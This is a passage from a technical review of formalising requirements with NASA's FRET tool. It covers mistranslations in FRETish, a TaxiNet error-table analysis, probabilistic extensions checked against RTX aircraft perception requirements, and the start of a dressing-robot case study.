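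For each of the 20 requirements, the thesis lists something that FRET made explicit, most often the responsible component, a trigger or a precondition. Some of this came from EARS, since the EARS versions already named the gateway. FRETish added timing. For example, the requirement to receive an update package gained a 60-second limit that was in neither the prose nor the EARS version.

However, some of the translations changed the meaning:

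- The prose forbids any update without the user's confirmation. The FRETish version is `sw_updater shall always satisfy user_notification`. This requires the updater to notify the user at every step, and it does not forbid an update that the user has refused.
- The EARS version has the gateway check the package size while the network is reliable. The FRETish version uses `Upon reliable_network` with "always", so once the network has become reliable, the gateway must check the size at every later step, even after the connection fails.
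- The prose allows a download if the package is "30% less than" the control unit's memory. In the next draft this became less than 30% of the memory, and in EARS less than 70%. The FRETish version requires the package always to be below 70% and leaves out the download.

FRET reported that the last of these was unrealisable and gave an example in which the value was 80. Carvalho changed the value to 50 in the simulator, saw the requirement hold and described it as realisable. But a requirement is realisable only if the component can satisfy it for every input, so holding for one value isn't enough. The size of an update presumably depends on the sender, in which case the car's software can't keep it below 70%. The software can only refuse packages that are too large, which is roughly what the EARS version required.

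Carvalho concludes that FRET makes requirements clearer, but that its users need training in formal logic and regular contact with its developers, because important features are undocumented. The translations above support the point about training. According to the project page for NASA's *FRET*, version 3.0 generates test cases from the requirements and measures their coverage. However, tests generated from a mistranslated requirement will repeat its mistake.

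### Language models as drafters

Language models could do some of the translation. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes a system called REACT, in which a model takes a requirement in ordinary English and writes a version in restricted English for each reading it finds. The system then shows the engineer example runs on which the versions differ. The engineer accepts or rejects each run until a single version is left, and a tool such as FRET translates that version into logic. For the airspeed requirement, the run shown earlier would separate two of the readings, and the engineer would only need to decide whether step 2 is acceptable.

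This addresses mistakes like Carvalho's, since judging an example is easier than predicting what "always" will do. But the paper presents a research idea and works through only one requirement, that a NASA rover following a path must go on to reach a traffic cone. It does not measure how often the model's versions are right or whether engineers make fewer mistakes with the model's help.

The engineer's choice is essential because the model may misinterpret specialised terms. It may also omit the intended reading from its list, so the engineer has to look for missing readings as well as reject wrong ones.

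Someone also has to check the two variables that the rover's formula depends on, `on_path` and `cone_encounter`. In the example, their values come from CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a caption. A variable is true if its score is above 0.4. The formula has an exact meaning, but only tests on labelled images can show how often a score above 0.4 means there is a cone in front of the rover.

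## NASA's neural-network taxiing requirements

TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. It takes a camera image and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle in degrees between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these numbers to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image. R-RAV, a project at NASA's Ames Research Center, takes a similar approach with a rover.

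### The 770 requirements

To prepare for extending FRET to learned components, some of its developers studied the requirements that projects were already writing. In *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023) manually reviewed 770 requirements from missions and industrial case studies that use AI. They reduced these to patterns with the project details removed, such as "The sw shall detect X% of occurrences of EVENT". They also collected 12 requirements on taxiing and pedestrian detection from the literature, and 11 from the R-RAV developers. The 2023 paper prints 13 patterns, while the 2024 sequel by Mavridou and colleagues reports 14 and prints four of them.

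Both papers report that most of the collected requirements use probabilities, but neither gives a percentage, or any count for accuracy, averages or confidence. Of the 13 printed patterns, five mention confidence, two an average, two a risk ratio (in collision avoidance, the risk with the system divided by the risk without it), and two a probability distribution or a "probable" event. The other two set a detection percentage and a maximum rate of events. None uses the word "accuracy", which appears only in the requirements from R-RAV and the literature. These counts don't show how common each kind of requirement was, because one pattern could represent hundreds of the 770 requirements or just a few.

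"Probability" also has a broad meaning here. One of the two examples in the 2023 paper is a pattern requiring software to detect a condition that makes some event probable. The pattern contains no number and doesn't allow the software to miss the condition occasionally. Of the 23 requirements from R-RAV and the literature, only three state a success or error rate. The claim about the majority must therefore rest mainly on the 770, which readers can see only as patterns.

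Some patterns require the software to report its own uncertainty, for example by estimating its confidence in an estimate. A single run can confirm that the software produces this number, but checking whether the number is right takes many runs. Other patterns describe the test rather than the software, such as one that calls for measuring an average over N repetitions. Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann warn that their sample is mostly from aerospace and that the patterns may be incomplete.

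### What a sentence about one run can express

The 2023 paper sorts requirements by whether the probability is absent, stated in the text, or recorded in a separate attribute. For templates, sorting them by the observations needed to judge them is more useful, because a classic FRETish formula is true or false of a single run.

| Requirement | What someone must observe | Does it fit classic FRETish? |
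|---|---|---|
| The angle is between −90 and 90 degrees | The network's outputs in one run | Yes |
| The network outputs distance and angle within X seconds of receiving an image | Images and outputs in one run | Yes, with care over the trigger |
| The aircraft does not veer off the runway (required level 100%) | Its true position throughout one run | Yes |
| The aircraft stays within a set distance of the centreline (required level 95%) | Its true position, in one run or over many | Only without the level |
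| The network achieves X% accuracy on training and Y% on testing | Its answers on two labelled datasets | No |
| The network is robust to small changes in the pixels | Its answers to pairs of similar images | No |

The angle requirement becomes `the network shall always satisfy angle >= -90 & angle <= 90`. This is easy to write and check but weak, since a network that always returned zero would satisfy it. R-RAV's matching requirement for distance allows values up to half the taxiway's width plus a margin, so the network's output can still show that the rover has left the taxiway. TaxiNet has no such margin. Its outputs are scaled to stay within 8 metres and 35 degrees, the limits of safe operation, so they cannot show that the aircraft has crossed those limits.

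If the latency requirement is written with "when" and "within" and an image arrives at every step, the deadline applies only to the first image, because the condition "image received" becomes true once and stays true.

Another R-RAV requirement is that the distance from the centreline drop below X metres "within T seconds and remain there". A single run is enough to check whether the rover meets it, but none of FRETish's ten timings has this meaning. A writer can work around this with a clock variable, as in `the rover shall always satisfy elapsed >= T => distance < X`, but must then decide when the clock starts, which the English requirement doesn't specify.

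### Levels outside the sentence

"The aircraft does not veer off the runway" has a required level of 100%, so "always" expresses it fully. The centreline limit has a level of 95%, and this attribute conflicts with the sentence "the aircraft shall always stay within the limit", because one brief excursion violates the sentence when it is written as a formula. An engineer who passes only the formula to a model checker omits the 95% and checks a much stricter requirement.

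The attribute is also ambiguous. Suppose an aircraft makes 20 taxi runs of 100 seconds each:

- In one series, it strays beyond the limit for 5 seconds in every run.
- In another, it strays for the whole of one run and never in the other 19.

In both series the aircraft is within the limit for 95% of the total time. If the requirement means 95% of the time in each run, the series with 5-second excursions passes and the other fails. If it means that 95% of runs have no excursion, the results are reversed. To express the first meaning, a writer must add a variable that counts time outside the limit. The second requires the probability field that Mavridou and colleagues added later.

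A pedestrian-detection requirement from the literature has a similar problem. It allows a detector to miss an object in no more than "1 in 5 frames" of a video. Two misses followed by eight detections meet this limit as an average over the ten frames, but not if it applies to every five consecutive frames. Temporal logic can express the limit on five consecutive frames because it involves a fixed number of steps, but it has no operator for an average over a run of any length.

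### Accuracy and local robustness

The accuracy requirement applies to a set of images collected and labelled in advance, and their order doesn't affect the score. Order does matter during a taxi run, because each of the network's outputs affects the steering and therefore the next image. A dataset also has no triggers, deadlines or modes, so most of FRETish's fields don't apply to it.

"Accuracy" also needs a definition for a network that returns distances and angles, since almost no output will be exactly right. Two other R-RAV requirements provide one by limiting the difference between each output and the true value to X.

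Local robustness is the property that small changes to an input do not change a network's output by more than a set amount. Judging it means comparing the network's answers to two inputs. Suppose images A and B show the same stretch of taxiway, but a few pixels are darker in B. The outputs may differ by at most 0.5 metres. Here are the distances that three networks return:

| | Image A | Image B | Robust for this pair? |
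|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | Yes |
| Network Q | 0.2 m | 3.1 m | No |
| Network R | 3.0 m | 3.1 m | Yes |

If the networks agree on all other images and the camera never produces both A and B in the same run, Q behaves exactly like P in runs with A and exactly like R in runs with B. Every run of Q is therefore also a run of P or R, which are both robust. Any formula about single runs that accepts all the runs of P and R must also accept all the runs of Q, so no such formula can pick out Q as the network that isn't robust.

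If A and B occur one after the other, a formula can compare the network's two outputs. But it covers only pairs that the camera produces in succession, whereas local robustness also covers images that no camera has taken. An engineer could instead write a requirement for an artificial component made of two copies of the network, each with its own image. If the images differ by less than a set amount, the outputs must too. This requirement fits FRETish, but it describes the artificial component rather than the one in the aircraft.

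Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann define local robustness as giving the same label to all points within a certain distance of one another. Taken literally, this would require a network to give every image the same label, because a series of small steps can turn any image into any other. The usual remedy is to require stable answers only around particular chosen images. Their comment on the R-RAV requirement comes closer to this, since it compares new inputs with ones from training. R-RAV also requires robustness to "irrelevant variations in the scene", which has the same structure but no measure of distance, so someone would have to list the irrelevant variations, such as shadows or tyre marks.

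### From a table of errors to the behaviour of an aircraft

The network's score on a dataset is related to how well the aircraft taxis, because the network's errors affect the steering. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated this effect for TaxiNet as two probabilities: that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline, which means leaving the taxiway, and that it ever turns more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

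TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, which makes a direct analysis of the network and the camera very difficult. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both with a table of error probabilities. They divided the distance into five ranges of 3.2 metres and the angle into three ranges of about 23 degrees, and then counted how often TaxiNet chose each range on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. These are the results for heading, with the number of images in brackets:

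| Actual heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% (4,748) | 30.4% (2,139) | 2.1% (148) |
| Left | 4.3% (91) | 95.7% (2,010) | 0% (0) |
| Right | 37.7% (744) | 10.7% (211) | 51.6% (1,017) |

TaxiNet gets the heading range right on 70% of the images. In 211 images, it classified an aircraft pointing right as pointing left. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that it makes no "blatant" errors, such as placing an aircraft on the left of the centreline when it is on the right, but this is true only of position, not heading.

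Their model of a taxi run repeats four steps:

1. The aircraft has a true position and heading, each in one of the ranges.
2. The model draws a reading of each at random, using the probabilities in the matching row of the table.
3. The controller chooses a steering action from the readings.
4. The action and the true state determine the next true state.

This is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all runs that cross a limit.

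A simplified controller that uses only the heading, and whose corrections each turn the aircraft by one range, shows how errors combine. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the network classifies its heading as left with probability 0.304, and the controller steers right. The aircraft now points right, but the network classifies this as left with probability 0.107. The controller then steers further right, and the aircraft passes the 35-degree limit. This sequence has a probability of 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3.3%. The most common misclassification is harmless on its own, because the controller usually has a chance to correct it. The overall accuracy of 70% is therefore of little use for judging safety without the rest of the table and the controller.

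Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a version with a runtime guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They extracted rules from TaxiNet that link the activity of certain neurons to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. About 82% of the images passed the check. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it hands control to a fallback such as the pilot.

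The paper gives the resulting probabilities only as charts. The model's code is in an extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). According to a hand calculation from that code, over three moves an aircraft that starts straight and on the centreline has roughly a 1% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 2% chance of turning too far. The guard roughly halves both. These figures are rough and do not appear in the paper, but they do not meet the 100% level attached to "does not veer off the runway". Boeing's system was at an early stage, and the company was more interested in trends than in exact values. It was retraining the network in response to the error tables.

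### What the table assumes

The percentages in the table are estimates from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, at levels from 95% to 99%. PRISM could analyse long runs in a fraction of a second, but the interval calculation finished within two hours only for the shortest runs. Short runs are still useful because the system steers only between waypoints that a separate planner sets.

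The intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data. No aircraft pointing left was read as pointing right in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. If the images are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 700, at 95% confidence.

A larger assumption is that the images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that these conditions do not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result an "average-case" analysis. The Markov chain also draws each reading independently, although errors on successive images tend to occur together. The guard's retries are treated as independent too. If 17.9% of images fail independently, the probability of three failures in a row is only 0.6%. If failures cluster, the system will hand over to the pilot much more often than the model predicts.

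Later error tables for TaxiNet show how much its accuracy depends on lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate partial tables for bright and dark images, each covering four combinations of position and heading. For an aircraft that is straight and on the centreline, 91% of the printed readings are correct in bright images and 44% in dark ones. In dark images, the network reads such an aircraft as pointing left (621 images) more often than as straight (499).

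A single table for all images hides the difference between bright and dark ones. Based only on the printed readings, the network misreads a straight aircraft as pointing left about 4% of the time in bright images and 54% in dark ones. If half of all runs are dark, the average is 29%, and a model with one table would give an 8.5% chance of two such misreadings in a row. But a short run is usually either bright or dark throughout. Calculating the chance separately for bright and dark runs and then averaging gives 14.7%, nearly all of it from the dark runs.

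A limit on the probability of leaving the taxiway must therefore specify the lighting conditions. Engineers could state the expected mix of bright and dark runs, but FRETish has no field for this. They could instead set a separate limit for each condition using the existing scope field, with "in darkness" as a mode, provided they define how dark that is.

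## Adding a probability field: an aircraft perception system for taxi, take-off and landing

The 95% level attached to the centreline limit could mean 95% of the time in each taxi run or 95% of all runs. In December 2025, Mavridou and colleagues extended FRETish so that a sentence can state the share of runs. A writer can now put a probability between "shall" and the timing:

`the aircraft shall with probability >= 0.95 always satisfy distance <= limit`

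At least 95% of runs must have no excursion, however brief. The field also accepts upper bounds, as in `the aircraft shall with probability < 0.01 eventually satisfy off_taxiway`. The extension is part of FRET 3.0, which NASA distributes as open-source software.

### Earlier catalogues of probabilistic patterns

Other researchers had already collected templates for probabilistic requirements. ProProST, published in 2008, has eight patterns and a structured English grammar. *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili, Grunske and colleagues, 2015) merged such patterns with others for the order of events and for deadlines. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time* (2022) describes the merged set as a way for non-experts to formalise requirements.

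*Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2022) derives 22 patterns from 51 published requirements for robot missions. The patterns also cover rewards, meaning quantities such as time or energy that add up along a run, so an engineer can limit a robot's energy use as well as its chance of failure. The patterns could express 20 of 21 benchmark requirements, and the accompanying tool could translate 15 of those 20 into logic.

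With these catalogues, an engineer picks a pattern and fills it in. FRET instead accepts a typed sentence and builds the formula from its fields, so a new field combines with all the old ones. Adding the probability field and a new kind of condition, "whenever", raised the number of template keys from 160 to 560. Mavridou and colleagues count 80 new keys without a probability and 320 with one. The options they describe give only 240 combinations with a probability (eight scopes, three kinds of condition and ten timings), so the 320 must include some further distinction.

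### The RTX perception system

The main test case came from the research centre of RTX, the group that owns Collins Aerospace, Pratt & Whitney and Raytheon. It supplied 21 requirements for a perception system that supports autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. The system estimates facts about the surroundings, such as whether there is a runway incursion (an aircraft, vehicle or person on the runway without permission). It works in four steps:

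1. Conventional sensors and learned ones, such as a camera with a neural network, feed separate pipelines. Each pipeline produces its own estimate.
2. Fault detection in each pipeline raises a flag if the sensor seems to have failed.
3. In the learned pipelines, an out-of-distribution detector also raises a flag if the input looks unlike the data the network was trained on.
4. A selector combines the estimates into one, which a controller or an emergency system can use.

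Here are six of the requirements, with simpler variable names:

| ID | FRETish version |
|---|---|
| P-001 | `whenever ideal_conditions the selector shall immediately satisfy estimate = truth` |
| P-006 | `in auto_takeoff mode whenever incursion the selector shall with probability > 0.99 at the next timepoint satisfy detected` |
| P-007 | `after auto_land mode the selector shall with probability > 0.99 eventually satisfy correct_exit_detected` |
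| P-012 | `upon incursion the detector shall with probability > 0.9999 before unsafe_distance satisfy detected` |
| P-017 | `whenever incursion the detector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy detected` |
| P-019 | `upon accurate the detector shall with probability > 0.99 for 10 ticks satisfy estimate = truth` |

Several of these refer to the ground truth. `incursion` means that something is on the runway, and `truth` is the actual value of whatever the system estimates. An analysis before flight can use them because a model of the system can contain both the truth and the estimate.

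Adding a probability field does not fix some problems the requirements already had. P-001 is circular if "ideal conditions" means conditions in which the estimate is right. It also requires the estimate to equal the true value exactly, which makes sense for a yes-or-no question but not for a distance. P-007 has no deadline, so a system that recognises the correct runway exit after passing it would comply.

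P-019 limits errors over a stretch of time, which an error rate per image cannot do. Once the detector is accurate, it must stay accurate for the next ten ticks with a probability above 0.99. If errors were independent, this would require an error rate of about 0.1% or less per tick. If errors cluster, the overall rate could be higher, as long as clusters rarely start.

### From one run to all possible runs

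A formula in classic FRET is true or false of a single run, so a statement about 99% of runs needs a logic that can describe the whole set of runs. According to *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023), Hansson and Jonsson introduced such a logic, PCTL, and Aziz, Singhal and Balarin introduced the more flexible PCTL\*. Both are based on older logics with operators for "on every path" and "on some path", where a path is one possible future. PCTL and PCTL\* replace these operators with P, which bounds the total probability of the paths that have a given property.

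FRET's formulas use the notation of PRISM, the model checker that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for TaxiNet. PRISM's *Property specification* gives the example `P<0.1[F<=100 num_errors > 5]`. F means "eventually" and `<=100` sets a limit of 100 time units, so the formula requires the probability of more than five errors in that time to be below 0.1. G means "always" and X means "at the next step".

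A PCTL\* formula is true or false at a state of a probabilistic model. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, like the one for TaxiNet. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a probability for each move between states, and labels that list the facts true in each state. The probabilities of all moves out of a state add up to 1. This invented chain describes a runway and a detector:

| Current state | Next: clear | Next: missed | Next: reported |
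|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (no incursion) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Missed (incursion, no report) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reported (incursion and report) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

FRET builds the formula for P-017 from the inside out:

1. The timing and response give `F<=10 detected`.
2. The probability field wraps this in `P>0.9999[...]`.
3. "Whenever incursion" adds `G(incursion => ...)`.
4. There is no scope to add, so FRET wraps the whole formula in `P>=1[...]`.

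The result is `P>=1[G(incursion => P>0.9999[F<=10 detected])]`, which means that, with probability 1, whenever there is an incursion, the probability that the detector reports it now or within the next ten ticks is greater than 0.9999.

We can check this on the example chain one state at a time. In the clear state there is no incursion, so nothing is required. In the reported state the response is already true. From the missed state, the detector fails only if it misses ten more times in a row, which has a probability of 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.000006. The probability of a timely report is therefore about 0.999994, and the chain satisfies P-017.

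This detector has a 30% chance of missing an incursion at each tick, yet it meets a bound of 0.9999 because the chain treats successive misses as independent. With a 40% miss rate, it would narrowly fail. If each tick is one image, at 30 images a second, the detector has a third of a second to respond, and misses that close together are unlikely to be independent.

### Where to put the probability

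Mavridou and colleagues considered three positions for the new field. For P-017, these would give the following formulas (without the outer `P>=1`):

| Position of the field | Formula | What the number bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sentence | `P>0.9999[G(incursion => F<=10 detected)]` | The probability that a whole run contains no late or missing report |
| Before the timing | `G(incursion => P>0.9999[F<=10 detected])` | The probability of a timely report, given an incursion |
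| Before the response | `G(incursion => F<=10 P>0.9999[detected])` | Nothing useful |

If the probability field comes just before the response, its value has no effect. In any given state the detector either reports an incursion or doesn't, so the probability inside the brackets is 1 or 0, and a bound of 0.5 gives the same result as one of 0.9999.

Putting the field at the start causes a different problem, vacuous satisfaction. A run with no incursion satisfies "if there is an incursion, report it" whatever the detector does. Suppose an incursion occurs in one run out of 20,000 and the detector is unplugged. The other 19,999 runs still satisfy the requirement, so it holds with probability 0.99995, and the unplugged detector meets the 0.9999 threshold.

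The same detector fails when the probability field comes before the timing. The outer part of the formula covers every state the model can reach, however rarely, and the bound must hold in every such state that has an incursion. Any detector would still pass on a model with no incursions, so engineers have to check that the trigger can occur.

If a sentence has no scope or condition, as in the centreline example, the probability applies to the whole requirement, and putting the field at the start would make no difference.

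### "Upon" and "whenever"

Classic FRETish conditions fire only when they become true. The extended language keeps this meaning for "upon" and its synonyms "when", "where" and "if". A condition introduced by the new keyword "whenever" fires at every step where it is true. A writer who wants modelled airspeed throughout a fault can now write `whenever fault_flag the controller shall immediately satisfy modelled_airspeed` instead of moving the condition into the response.

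The keywords also differ when there is a deadline. In this run, suppose the detector has to report an incursion within two ticks, and leave the probability aside for a moment:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incursion | F | T | T | T | T | F |
| Detected | F | F | T | F | F | F |

With "upon", the only trigger is at step 1, and the report at step 2 is in time. With "whenever", steps 1 to 4 are all triggers. The trigger at step 3 fails because there is no report at step 3, 4 or 5. P-012 uses "upon", so one timely report is enough. P-017 uses "whenever", so the detector must repeat its report at least every few ticks while the incursion lasts.

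This choice matters more when a requirement includes a probability. Suppose glare sometimes develops during an incursion and blinds the camera for 20 ticks. If P-017 used "upon", the glare would matter only by making a report in the first ten ticks of the incursion less likely. With "whenever", the bound must also hold from the moment the camera is blinded, when the probability of a report within ten ticks is zero, so P-017 fails however rare such glare is.

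"Whenever" also lets writers require something to happen repeatedly. If the condition stays true, a robot can satisfy a requirement written with "upon" and "eventually" by returning to its charger once, whereas "whenever" requires it to keep returning.

"When" and "whenever" are nearly interchangeable in everyday English, so a writer could easily confuse them. "Where" can mislead people who know EARS, which uses it only for optional product features. The RTX engineers singled out conditions and modes as parts of the language that go beyond "the immediate natural intuition of a novice user".

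### What a bound of 0.9999 allows

The bound in P-017 applies to each incursion separately. If a detector reports each one in time with a probability only just above 0.9999, and a fleet encounters 10,000 independent incursions, the probability of at least one late or missing report is about 63% (1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>). Reducing this to 1% would require no more than about one late or missing report per million incursions. Whoever sets the bound therefore has to estimate how many incursions there will be. Putting the probability at the start of the sentence would have limited the total risk over a run, which is the one advantage of that position.

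The formula also doesn't average over different circumstances. Suppose one incursion in ten happens in fog, and a detector misses one in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 2,000 in fog. Its average miss rate is about one in 17,000, better than the one in 10,000 that P-017 allows. Whether it passes depends on how the engineers build the model:

- If the model has no separate states for fog, it uses the average, and the detector passes.
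- If fog is already part of the state when an incursion begins, the bound must hold in fog as well, and the detector fails.

Both models can reproduce the same overall error rate. The stricter result is probably more useful for safety, since the detector's record in sunshine does not help an aircraft that encounters an incursion in fog. But the sentence does not require the engineer to include fog.

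The English and formal versions of P-012 disagree. The English text requires a probability "greater than 0.99%", which is less than one in a hundred, while the FRETish version requires 0.9999, or 99.99%. Read literally, the English would accept a detector that misses 99% of incursions. The writer may have meant 0.99 or 99.99%, and the English version of P-017, which uses 99.99%, suggests the latter. FRET can't catch such a mistake because both numbers are valid probabilities.

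The timing in P-012 also reintroduces the vacuity problem. The detector must report the incursion "before" the aircraft reaches an unsafe distance, but in FRETish, a requirement with "before" also holds if the stop event never happens, even without a response. If only one incursion in 20,000 leads to an unsafe distance, an unplugged detector satisfies P-012 with a probability of 0.99995. P-017 avoids this by setting a fixed deadline, although its English and formal versions also differ slightly. "Before 10 time units" seems to exclude the tenth tick, while "within 10 ticks" includes it.

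### How many published requirements fit

To see how much the extended language can express, Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements from four sources:

| Source | Requirements | Expressible in FRETish |
|---|---|---|
| The survey behind ProProST | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite ProProST | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark of probabilistic models | 38 | 30 |
| RTX | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 334 (85%) |

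Of the 57 failures, 49 come from limits on expressing timing that classic FRETish already had. For example, the language cannot combine "until" with a deadline or require something to happen between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The other eight failures are requirements that place one probability inside another, such as a bound on the chance of reaching a state from which success is likely. The figure of 49 comes from the counts for each source. The paper's text gives 44, apparently leaving out five requirements with unusual time intervals.

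The 85% is a share of the requirements that PCTL\* can express. Mavridou and colleagues excluded requirements that need other logics, such as those about rewards or the long-run share of time spent in a state, so the share of all probabilistic requirements that fit FRETish is probably lower. A requirement to stay near the centreline 95% of the time in the long run, for example, would be excluded.

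Five of the 560 template keys account for 233 of the 334 requirements, or 69.8%:

| Scope | Condition | Timing | All 334 | RTX's 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Within | 84 | 0 |
| None | None | Eventually | 70 | 0 |
| None | Upon | Within | 39 | 1 |
| None | None | Until | 25 | 0 |
| None | Whenever | Within | 15 | 2 |

More than half of the requirements have neither a scope nor a condition, so the position of the probability field does not affect them. At least 138 use "within", which none of the 211 requirements in the four earlier FRET case studies did. Many of the published requirements were written for people who already had a model and needed a number from it, such as the probability that a network fills up by a certain time.

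Only three of the 21 RTX requirements use one of the five common keys. Seven (a third) have a scope, compared with 14 (4.2%) of the whole collection. The RTX partner was surprised that so few requirements in the literature have scopes, because modes are common in control software. Two of the four sources depend on ProProST, so the collection may reflect the habits of one research community. The RTX set is probably the better guide for aircraft, although it is small and comes from one company.

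Writing the RTX requirements took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, with a partner who knew formal logic. The partner reported that the tool makes PCTL\* accessible to typical engineers after a short learning period. One of the paper's authors works at the RTX research centre, so this isn't an independent opinion. RTX used the formulas to analyse its own PRISM model, but the evaluation in the paper covers only whether FRETish could express the requirements, not whether the system met them.

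### Testing the translation

For classic FRETish, Conrad and colleagues had proved that each formula has the same meaning as its sentence. The proof for the probabilistic version covers less. Mavridou and colleagues showed that the translation always finishes and always produces a grammatically valid PCTL\* formula, but a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. They checked the meaning by testing:

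1. A program generates a small random Markov chain with a finite number of paths.
2. An oracle, a separate program based on the intended meaning of the template key, works out whether the chain should satisfy the requirement.
3. PRISM evaluates the formula on the same chain, and the program compares the two answers.

The tests covered all 560 keys and used more than 7,000 chains. They uncovered at least one error that a human reader could easily have missed. For requirements that apply "in" a mode, the translation had used an operator that imposes no constraint if the mode never ends, so the requirement would not have constrained a system that stayed in take-off mode forever. The correct operator applies whether or not the mode ends.

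A similar problem may remain in the explanation of P-006. According to the paper, the detector must report an incursion at the next step unless the current step is the last one in take-off mode. However, the expression printed for this part joins "detected at the next step" and "this is not the last step" with "and", so an incursion at the last step would break the requirement whatever the detector did.

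There is also a question about the oracle. It takes each path that satisfies the requirement, multiplies the probabilities along it, and compares the result with the bound. PCTL\* adds up the probabilities of all such paths before making the comparison. Suppose a requirement has a bound of 0.9 and a deadline of two ticks, and the detector in the example chain has just missed an incursion. It can succeed in two ways:

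- It reports the incursion at the next tick, with a probability of 0.7.
- It misses again and reports the incursion one tick later, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The two paths' probabilities add up to 0.91, so the PCTL\* formula is true. Each path alone falls short of 0.9, so the published algorithm would put both in its list of bad paths. The program presumably adds the probabilities, since it would otherwise have reported errors in many correct formulas, but the published algorithm has no such step. This makes it hard to judge from the paper how well the tests cover deadlines, the most common timing in the collection.

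### The model behind the number

Even a perfect translation of P-017 doesn't show whether a detector complies. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) explains that probabilistic model checking verifies whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. Engineers therefore have to supply a probabilistic model of the detector and its surroundings. They could instead estimate the rate by testing, but a bound of 0.9999 would require tens of thousands of staged incursions.

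For the RTX system, a model must include the error rates of each pipeline, the fault flags and the out-of-distribution detectors, and describe how these errors coincide. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 0.5% of incursions, and the selector reports an incursion if either of them does. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.0025% of incursions, well within the 0.01% that P-017 allows. If the radar also misses a tenth of the incursions that the camera misses, perhaps because the same obstacle blocks both, the figure rises to 0.05%, five times the limit. Measuring each sensor's error rate separately can't distinguish these cases.

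One way to obtain the numbers is to count a network's errors on labelled images, as the TaxiNet study did. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* used PCTL formulas such as `P=?[F(cte = -1)]`, which makes PRISM calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway instead of comparing it with a bound. The calculated probability is useful before anyone has settled on an acceptable number. Unlike a true-or-false result, it also shows how far a design is from meeting the bound.

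If error rates depend on conditions, as TaxiNet's do on lighting, engineers can build a separate Markov chain for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for bright and dark conditions. It treats a journey as a sequence of bright and dark stretches, and can bound the probability of failure even if their order isn't known in advance. Given a maximum acceptable probability of failure, it can also find the starting positions from which the aircraft would stay within that limit. Engineers should record those starting positions as an assumption alongside the requirement.

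FRETish has no field for such assumptions or for the model they belong to. Two teams could check the same sentence with the same tool and get opposite answers because only one assumed that the camera and radar fail independently.

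## Writing probabilities into requirements for a dressing robot

Most of the RTX requirements already included probabilities. Requirements based on a hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways a system could hurt someone) often use phrases like "timely" or "a high level of accuracy" instead, which engineers have to turn into numbers. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues did this in *Plenty to FRET About* for a robot that helps people dress.

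### The robot and its hazards

The hazards come from *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021), which describes a two-armed Baxter robot that helps someone put on a jacket or surgical gown. Once the user agrees by voice, the robot finds the garment, grasps it and moves it onto the user, who then confirms that the task is complete.

For each step of the robot's program, they asked what would happen if the step was missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They found 105 hazards this way and 41 more in a separate analysis of users' mistakes. They graded the hazards by severity, from annoyance to serious injuries such as sprains, but did not set a tolerable frequency for any of them. Taylor and colleagues later used the hazards to write 146 requirements in English.

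Chakraborty and colleagues do not state whether any part of the robot is learned. It has to recognise garments, limbs and speech, which neural networks often do, and the 2021 system requirements include learning dressing motions, but neither study describes a trained component. The Baxter case is therefore evidence about imperfect sensing and unpredictable users, and only indirectly about learned controllers. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), by contrast, describes a dressing robot with a control policy trained in simulation, fine-tuned on real data and tested with 12 people in 264 trials.

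### From 146 requirements to 117

The work took ten weeks. An expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory reviewed all 146 requirements, and two researchers wrote them in FRETish. The dressing expert and a FRET expert then checked every FRETish version. The team spent about ten hours discussing unclear requirements with the dressing expert, but did not record how often these discussions changed a first draft.

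The final set has 117 distinct FRETish requirements, ten of which include a probability. Some English requirements had to be split. S17, about a user who blocks the robot's path, became three: pause and remind the user to keep still, warn a user who moves out of range, and make an emergency stop if there is a risk of collision. Others were merged because their FRETish versions were the same, as with S11, from a different stage of dressing, and the first part of S17.

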